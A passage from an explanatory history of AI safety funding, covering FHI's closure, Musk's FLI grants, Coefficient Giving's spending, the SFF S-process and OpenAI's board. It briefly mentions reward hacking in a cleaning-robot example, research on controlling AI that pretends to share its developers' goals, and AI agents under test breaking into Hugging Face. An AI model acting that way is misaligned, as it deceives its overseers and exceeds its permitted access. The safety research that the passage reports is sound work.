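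Staff advised public bodies but had no formal power in them. Sandberg names eight who gave evidence or talks to the British Parliament. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and Toby Ord advised the office of the UN secretary-general. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in his 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly. The quotation shows that Ord's book had reached Johnson or his speechwriters, but not that it changed a policy.

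### The closure and the 1996 email

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. A university spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times said that Oxford had decided to close FHI after considering the best structures for its research, as it regularly does, and acknowledged the institute's important contribution to the field.

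FHI's staff had some reason to complain. They once counted 308 emails spent getting a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". It once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and criticised Bostrom in his resignation letter for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional body with similar interests, outlived FHI in the same faculty, so dislike of the subject is unlikely to fully explain FHI's closure.

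Ough's sympathies seem to lie mostly with FHI, and his magazine, Asterisk, discloses funding from Open Philanthropy. He nevertheless reports that FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy and that, according to staff, the university took this badly. The donation behind the 2018 grant had been the largest in the faculty's history, yet it did not win FHI better treatment, and the hiring freeze left much of the grant unspent.

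On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted Bostrom's apology for an email Bostrom had sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email Bostrom wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said this did not mean he disliked black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear him. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself when he learned it was about to come out.

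In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He also wrote that whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive". The case for preventing human extinction does not depend on any claim about race, but Bostrom had left the genetic question open, so his critics could reasonably ask how much his views had changed.

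The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The dates give this some support, since the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public. The suspension still did harm by keeping him away for months while his colleagues were looking for a way to save the institute. According to *Media resources and contact information*, a page about him for journalists, Bostrom has since founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and is its director of research.

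### How Musk's gift worked

Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity, in 2014. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which led to a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. Over 8,000 people signed the letter, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020).

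Musk took part in the conference and then gave FLI $10 million. He may have settled on the sum and the recipient there, but he already had ties to these circles as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found (CSER, 2015). Ough calls the gift the first major funding for AI safety, although Thiel and others had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for years. Open Philanthropy makes the narrower claim that the resulting grants were the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject.

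FLI had $6 million of Musk's money to give away in the first round, and invited proposals for research projects and new centres. Almost 300 teams applied. Expert reviewers chose finalists, and a panel made the final decisions in late June. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winners, roughly one in eight applicants, who would share about $7 million over three years.

Open Philanthropy provided the extra $1,186,000. One of its staff had read the first applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the grantmaker, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones without funding. Musk also required FLI to spread his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project used part of the first year's money but none of the money for the next two, so FLI could not spend the full $6 million if it funded short projects. Open Philanthropy's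 grant avoided this problem. The grantmaker thought it very unlikely that FLI would otherwise have funded the extra projects, but fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's account of the programme is unusually frank for a donor's, although FLI staff reviewed it before publication. FLI was helping to choose projects while also applying for Open Philanthropy's money, so it had a reason to make the proposals sound good. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's information had led it to expect.

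The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The others averaged roughly $150,000. They included $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Three projects tried to teach machines what people want by having them observe human behaviour. Others dealt with AI's economic effects and with systems that explain their decisions to people. A good part of the money went to people who already believed in the cause. Yudkowsky's institute received a grant for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total.

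### Did the grants make AI safety respectable?

The programme attracted established computer scientists. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, led one of the projects on learning human values, though he already knew the subject, having given the keynote address at an FHI conference in 2013. The Future of Life Institute (2015) also named Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich among its grant recipients.

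It had less success with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and was already behind much of the progress in AI. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was under-represented among the funded projects, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. It suspected that the long application and small awards had put people off. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. According to a New York Times report that Belfield cites, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock, which was more than the average award.

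Some recipients later published work that machine learning researchers could test. Owain Evans of FHI had led another of the funded projects on human values. In *Trial without Error* (2017), he and his colleagues had a person watch a program learn to play video games and block any disastrous move. A second program learned to copy the person's decisions and then replaced the person. The method prevented every disaster when disasters were easy to recognise, but only some in a harder game. Sandberg says FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences partly because people in the field doubted that AI safety contained any real science.

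*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) probably did more to answer that doubt. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
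- **Oversight:** its owners are too busy to check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed surroundings:** habits that it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine, so researchers could work on them with the systems they already had.

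The paper could easily have appeared without FLI's grants, although two of its authors had been involved with them. Amodei had reviewed applications, and Paul Christiano had led one of the funded projects. Reading hundreds of proposals may have helped Amodei see what was missing, but he was already advising Open Philanthropy when he read them. The paper also dealt mainly with modern machine learning, the area the grants had served least well.

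The following year Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Shane Legg of DeepMind and two others published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compare two short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that the model scores highly. Ough writes that a version of this method now underlies every major language model. Leike had been at FHI and Christiano had held an FLI grant, so both institutes helped support people who later changed how companies build AI. The method also made the companies' products more useful, which is probably why they adopted it so widely.

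Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark and lists many groups that formed over the next few years to study AI's effects on society. They include Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but also the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on bias and other present harms. One group on Belfield's list, which studies fairness in machine learning, began in December 2014, a month before the conference. Concern about AI was already growing among people with no particular interest in superintelligence. FLI's grants probably made it easier for academics to say they worked on AI safety, but Musk's money was only one of several causes.

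### Buterin's gift and the turn to campaigning

In 2015 FLI relied entirely on volunteers, and Open Philanthropy worried that nobody working on the grants had professional experience of publicity. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million at the time, over sixty times as much as Musk's gift. The coins were Shiba Inu, a joke currency with a very unstable price, so FLI could hardly have sold them all for that much.

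FLI's demands on AI companies have become much stronger since its first open letter, which a company could support without changing its plans. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, its open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and Russell signed, but no major laboratory paused in response. In October 2025, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

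FLI was campaigning before Buterin's gift. In the summer of 2015 it published a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. Buterin's money allowed a far larger organisation than the volunteers of 2015 could have run, but an open letter costs little, and FLI could probably have published its 2023 letter without him.

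## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as the main funder

Musk and Buterin each gave the Future of Life Institute one very large sum. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have funded AI safety continuously since 2015, mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2025 it provided about 70% of the known philanthropic funding for AI safety.

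### How the couple came to fund AI safety

Tuna left her job as a Wall Street Journal journalist to work on philanthropy full-time, according to Wikiwand's *Coefficient Giving*, and in 2011 the couple started a foundation, Good Ventures. They have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes.

They set up a separate project with GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had founded, instead of hiring their own staff to find recipients. In a conversation with Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna recalled setting up the project. It began inside GiveWell, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and started to operate independently in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation's role for most of this history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

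Karnofsky, who led the project, had started out as a critic of the Singularity Institute, the first AI safety organisation. In May 2012, he published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, explaining why he would not recommend it to donors. He thought the institute had achieved little and lacked impressive endorsements. He also objected that a very capable AI need not act on its own. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. He thought a far more intelligent program could be the same kind of "tool", and that the institute had neglected this possibility. Drexler developed a similar idea at FHI years later.

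In September 2016 Karnofsky published "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About". One of the three was the danger from advanced AI, which he now took much more seriously. By then Open Philanthropy had added money to FLI's first round of grants. In 2016 it also gave $500,000 to MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, while stating strong reservations about its research. Far more money followed Karnofsky's change of mind than followed Tallinn's. It is also among the better documented in this history, because Karnofsky wrote down both opinions when he held them.

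The grantmaker's reasons have changed as well. Alexander Berger, its chief executive since 2023, joined to work on global health and was at first a bit sceptical about AI. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he summed up the original case as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That is the expected-value argument of "Astronomical Waste", and the Pascal's mugging objection applies to it. The head of the AI programme now argues mostly from urgency. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, which would make the work worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

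When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, it turned all its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Twelve outside donors had joined a $125 million fund against lead poisoning the year before. Coefficient is looking for people who give more than $250,000 a year. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed in 2025. Little of that outside money seems to have gone to AI. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient answered a question about other donors with the example of $300 million for global health and wellbeing.

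### From a cause to a grant

Staff first choose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Within a cause such as lead poisoning, they can compare projects by how much lead remains in people's blood. No such measurement exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that where a goal is this hard to measure, staff set intermediate goals, compare projects by judgement and rank them. The opinions of a few people therefore strongly influence which projects get funded. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide by a platform that also makes grants, counts 43 staff on the teams that choose AI grants.

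Most of Coefficient's AI grants start with its staff's own research rather than an application, although it also publishes calls for proposals. One member of staff, the grant investigator, then looks into the project. Since a reorganisation in 2026, a typical grant has needed active approval from only one other person. In one case, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after staff first spoke to him. He is setting up an institute to draw other mathematicians into AI safety.

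Open Philanthropy formally recommends grants, because it advises the donors who provide the money. In a typical database entry, it "recommended a gift" of $517,693 over two years for Cambridge researchers to develop a test of how well AI systems do data science. In another entry, Luke Muehlhauser, the head of its AI governance grants, recommended a gift to RAND, an American policy institute.

Open Philanthropy used to publish more. On its page about a $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, a small research group, it named the investigator and disclosed that he and AI Impacts had reviewed the text before publication (Longterm Wiki reproduces the page). In its early years it also published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and wrote candidly about the possible drawbacks of people it was hiring. It later concluded that this degree of openness "didn't scale well". Each fund now has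 its own list of grants, and some of the biggest grants are missing. In November 2026 Manifund could not find Coefficient's largest ever AI safety grant, of $160 million, in the public lists.

The AI Impacts grant renewed support given in December 2016. A funder probably has most influence at renewal, because by then the organisation has staff whose salaries depend on the decision. Coefficient has recently used renewals to make organisations bigger. It gave Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Coefficient's staff also encourage organisations to return with larger plans, and since September 2026 they have been looking for founders to start new organisations.

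### Spending to 2026

Coefficient's own totals for AI safety and the amounts in its public lists differ a good deal:

| Year | Commitments, by Coefficient's count | Public lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | about $46 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $28 million by late October, technical work only |
| 2025 | $351 million | $409 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | $287 million by the autumn |

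The middle column covers technical research, security and field-building, which is spending on careers, training and organisations to enlarge the field. For 2025, the public figure adds $324 million from a fund for AI to $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it includes some work that is only partly about AI. The public figures are also incomplete. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, more than its lists showed for the whole year to the autumn. A comment on the forum post *Historical EA funding data* suggested that the database was at one point missing up to half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

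Commitments are not the same as spending, since many grants last several years. Even so, the amounts have grown at a remarkable rate. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. These are some of the largest awards that it or Manifund has announced:

| Recipient | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving | alignment research | $160 million |
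| Redwood Research | ways to control AI systems that may be working against their users | over $70 million for two years |
| Epoch AI | data on AI progress | $68 million for three years |
| BlueDot Impact | courses and small grants for newcomers | $25.6 million for three years |

Other large recipients include MIRI, FHI, Georgetown University and OpenAI, which received $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy also gave $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation. This funding supports field-building for several causes, including AI safety.

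The totals do not show how much goes to technical research, to policy and to field-building. In the post about its expansion, Coefficient names four AI grants made in 2026, worth about $308 million in total. Roughly $240 million of that, or 78%, went to technical research, and the rest went to Epoch AI. Coefficient picked these grants to illustrate its ambitions, so technical research's share of all its AI funding could be quite different. In 2025, the general fund for catastrophic risks, which pays for a lot of field-building, made up 21% of the public total. The money for careers helps support MATS, a training programme that takes more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

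Policy is the hardest part to estimate because the AI fund's total combines spending on policy work and technical research.

### Its share of the philanthropic money

Manifund gives figures or estimates for what the main funders donated to AI safety in 2025:

| Funder | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million |
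| Macroscopic | $30 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** |

Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million total, or 72%. If only its AI fund is counted, its share is $324 million of $481 million, or 67%. The table has no figure for the Astralis Foundation, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or for FLI, which gave about $7 million in 2025. If both amounts are added to the 2025 total, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 68%. About 70% is therefore a fairly good estimate.

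The share is likely to be lower in 2026, even though Coefficient is giving much more. Manifund's forecasts for all funders add up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient's $1 billion is 54%. The next largest is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. That figure is a guess, and by November the foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Some money also appears twice in such totals, because one funder often gives to another. In 2022, for example, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy.

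These sums exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, government spending, and undisclosed gifts. The chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. If all such spending counted, Coefficient's share would be much smaller. But a company's safety team cannot replace an outside group that checks the company, and for such groups the philanthropic share is the more useful number.

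### Tallinn's fund and the S-process

Jaan Tallinn funds the field mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. For each round, the fund recruits a dozen or so outside evaluators, called recommenders, rather than relying on one permanent team of grantmakers. It combines the recommenders' opinions in what it calls the "S-process", short for simulation process.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how the fund allocates grants. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, given how much the organisation already has. Tallinn makes a similar estimate about the recommenders to decide how much to defer to each one. A program then simulates many ways of delegating the money and calculates the grants. Recommenders discuss and revise their estimates during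 the round, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

In this simplified, invented example, he has $300,000 to give to a research lab and a campaign group. He trusts three recommenders equally and lets each direct $100,000 in turn. They score the value of each $100,000 as follows:

| | Lab, first $100,000 | Lab, second | Lab, third | Campaign, first $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
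| Ben | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Ana gives her $100,000 to the lab. Ben does too, because he values the lab's second $100,000 at 5 and the campaign's first at only 1. Cleo sees no value in giving the lab any more, so she gives hers to the campaign. The lab gets $200,000 and the campaign $100,000. If Tallinn had followed the average scores, the lab would have received all $300,000, since even its third $100,000 scores higher on average than the campaign's first. The S-process lets one person who strongly favors a project fund it even if most of the others think it is worthless.

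MIRI's result in 2025 is an example of this. The recommenders were divided into a main track, a track for projects related to fairness and a track for projects related to freedom. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three people in the freedom track. It received nothing from the fairness track or from a simulated extra recommender that uses everyone's average scores. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both work at MIRI, were recommenders that year, but they were in the main track, which contributed only $46,000. Most of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, so MIRI had to raise donations elsewhere to claim it.

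The fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of the year's money under AI. The largest recommendation was about $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of how AI might develop. In 2026 the main round nearly doubled, to $63.1 million across 115 grants. Most of the increase came from a second donor, Moskovitz, who is providing $29 million alongside Tallinn's $34.1 million. Organisations that apply to SFF for funding independent of Moskovitz, the field's biggest donor, may now be receiving some of his money.

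The 2026 round also went less smoothly. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some projects those evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The fund later withdrew its recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable. The donors still decide whether to pay, however many recommenders take part.

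### Whether one funder narrows the field

If most of the money comes from one funder, researchers have a reason to propose what that funder already likes and to keep their criticism of it to themselves. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because projects that nobody proposed leave no record. A few episodes since 2024 give some evidence about the funder's role.

By late October 2024, Open Philanthropy's database showed $28 million of grants for technical AI safety that year. About $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Grants for everything else had fallen by around 80% since 2022. The person who counted the grants complained that very little of the money went directly towards making AI systems safe. He also worried that evaluations would give people a very good understanding of dangerous systems without stopping anyone from building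 them.

A member of the grantmaking staff replied that the year was not over and that some approved grants were not yet public. Many of the evaluation grants had come from one call for proposals. The staff member also argued that evaluations can make people safer, because evidence of dangerous abilities could persuade people to pay for safeguards. Open Philanthropy has since argued that such tests were not on track to do what people expected, and that independent evaluators had too little access to the companies' systems.

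The reply is reasonable, and the count relied mostly on grant titles. It probably also missed technical training, which Open Philanthropy often paid for from another budget. But if a single call for proposals can account for much of a year's technical grants, the funder's preferences matter a great deal. The concentration on evaluations does not seem to have lasted. In November 2025 Redwood Research received $36.6 million for work on controlling AI and on systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, nearly twice the total for evaluation grants in the 2024 count. The grant to Resolution was more than eight times that total.

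In June 2024 Good Ventures pulled out of several smaller areas, including wild animal welfare and the question of whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. It also stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Berger said the areas it left made up less than 5% of annual grantmaking. Moskovitz explained that, besides the money spent, controversial grants took up the couple's time and attention and hurt their reputation. Effective altruists normally judge a grant by how much good it does, but here the donors' own comfort also mattered, and nobody had shown that the work had become less useful.

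Other donors replaced some of the money. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in 2025, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on the welfare of AI systems. Moskovitz returned in 2026 as one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, Lightcone's new grantmaking platform, planning to give about $5 million to its first round. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

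Groups that want to halt AI development make a more serious accusation. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported this, discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder. Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky now works there, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Karnofsky has also argued for safety measures that don't slow companies down.

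Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he said he didn't think his organisation had the same personal stakes as the others involved. The couple moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from them. In October 2026 Coefficient said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares they acquire by investing in AI or biosecurity companies.

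These measures cover money but not friendship or shared opinions, which may matter more. Still, a refusal alone does not establish Coefficient's motive. It may simply think that street protests and petitions are unlikely to work, as it thinks about many proposals it turns down. MIRI's record does not settle the question either, because Open Philanthropy was its biggest funder but gave most of the money before MIRI made campaigning for a halt its main work. The funding does show that a group campaigning for a halt has had more success with Tallinn, whose published priorities include speed limits for AI and off-switches.

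Coefficient's best evidence that it has not been protecting AI companies is the work of Redwood Research. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then asked Redwood and another nonprofit, METR, to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. Berger says a group like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, since governments have struggled to keep such experts and few companies would pay for their own critics.

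TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out a weakness in this arrangement. If much of the next wave of donations comes from people with shares in AI companies, a fall in share prices would cut the budget for checking those companies, perhaps when they most needed it. Most of Coefficient's money has so far come from Facebook, so Redwood has not depended as much on Anthropic's or OpenAI's value. That could change soon. Moskovitz's wealth was around $10 billion in early 2026, judging by Transformer's comparison of it with the Anthropic founders' pledges, and Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion this year. Without new donors or large investment gains, the couple could keep that up for about five years.

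## OpenAI, a $30 million grant and a seat on the board

Open Philanthropy's grants usually pay for work and give the funder no formal power over the recipient. In 2017 it made an exception for OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. It recommended $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, when it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had his job back, and two of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

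### Why the founders started OpenAI

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. The exchange is in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog. Shane Legg had defended joining the race on similar grounds before he co-founded DeepMind, which Google owned by 2015.

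Fear of human extinction was part of the motive for founding OpenAI, at least for Musk. He traces the company to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to a New York Times account that readers posted below the emails, Musk said intelligent machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

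But the emails contain much more about who would control AI than about extinction. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman gave much the same reason under oath ten years later. Worry about extinction may explain why Musk cared about AI at all and had already paid for safety research, but to pay for a laboratory to compete with Google, he also had to believe that Google was the wrong company to control AI.

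Effective altruists had little to do with the founding. Altman did propose Dustin Moskovitz as one of five people to govern the project, alongside himself, Musk, Bill Gates and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. He may have wanted Moskovitz for his money or experience, not his views on charity. Musk agreed to the proposal, but by November the plan was a board of Altman, Musk and the deep learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later.

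OpenAI's founders encountered rationalists mainly as critics. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a post from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex. "Should AI Be Open?" argued that giving AI away might let a careless or malicious person build a dangerous system. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever answered that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to advanced AI, and that sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime.

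### The grant and the ties behind it

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the work the money would fund. Karnofsky would visit OpenAI about once a week and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

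Open Philanthropy paid so much because it thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, a leading AI laboratory would affect the outcome far more than any organisation that only studied the risks.

Fortune (2024), citing an OpenAI blog post, reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore around a fifth of the total, a large contribution but one OpenAI could probably have managed without. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had looked back at messages from the time, described Altman's attitude as friendly and inviting, with "no worries if not".

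The page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier on the page, Open Philanthropy names OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable partners and says it relied largely on its technical advisers' views. It does not say whether Amodei and Christiano took part in that judgement about their own employer. The disclosure made the conflict of interest public but did not remove it. OpenAI staff also reviewed the page before publication.

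Hoffman (2017), an early critic of the grant, wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the real benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement rather than the money, because people worried about AI would take it as a sign that they could back the laboratory. The endorsement's value is hard to measure, but it may have been worth more to OpenAI than the $30 million because the laboratory was competing with Google for researchers.

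### What the board could legally do

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations would pay for enough computing power, and they discussed starting a company. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk gave OpenAI $38 million. He wanted a majority of the new company's shares and initial control of it. Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that his plan could make him a dictator over AGI. Musk broke off the talks and left the board in February 2018.

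Karnofsky apparently disliked the idea of a company too. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, reported that Altman said Karnofsky was "irked" and might offer much more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million. This account is third-hand, and Karnofsky had promised nothing.

OpenAI set up its company anyway, in March 2019, under the nonprofit's control. Altman sent Musk a draft announcement that describes the rules:

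- The company's main legal duty was to OpenAI's charter, which commits it to making AGI benefit everyone. Investors came second.
- The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything above that.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

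In 2022 Altman told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. The board could also dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. OpenAI's directors could use their powers at any time, whereas DeepMind's Ethics Board seems to have had authority only over a future AGI.

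### Toner and McCauley

The draft announcement lists eight directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other five included Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018. She testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. She was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

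Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He was married to Daniela, so he could hardly have stayed on the board of a direct competitor. Helen Toner joined that September. She had worked for Open Philanthropy before helping to start a research centre at Georgetown University with its funding. She did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board, but its influence there in effect passed from its head to a former employee.

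### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but considered it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Removing Altman took four votes, and only four of the six directors might have voted for it.

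Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided in her, according to WSOC-TV's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. The three independent directors asked him for evidence. He feared a leak, so he sent them a 52-page document in a self-deleting email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". The first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the document came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

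The board voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a short summary of trial coverage. On Friday it announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman also lost his board seat.

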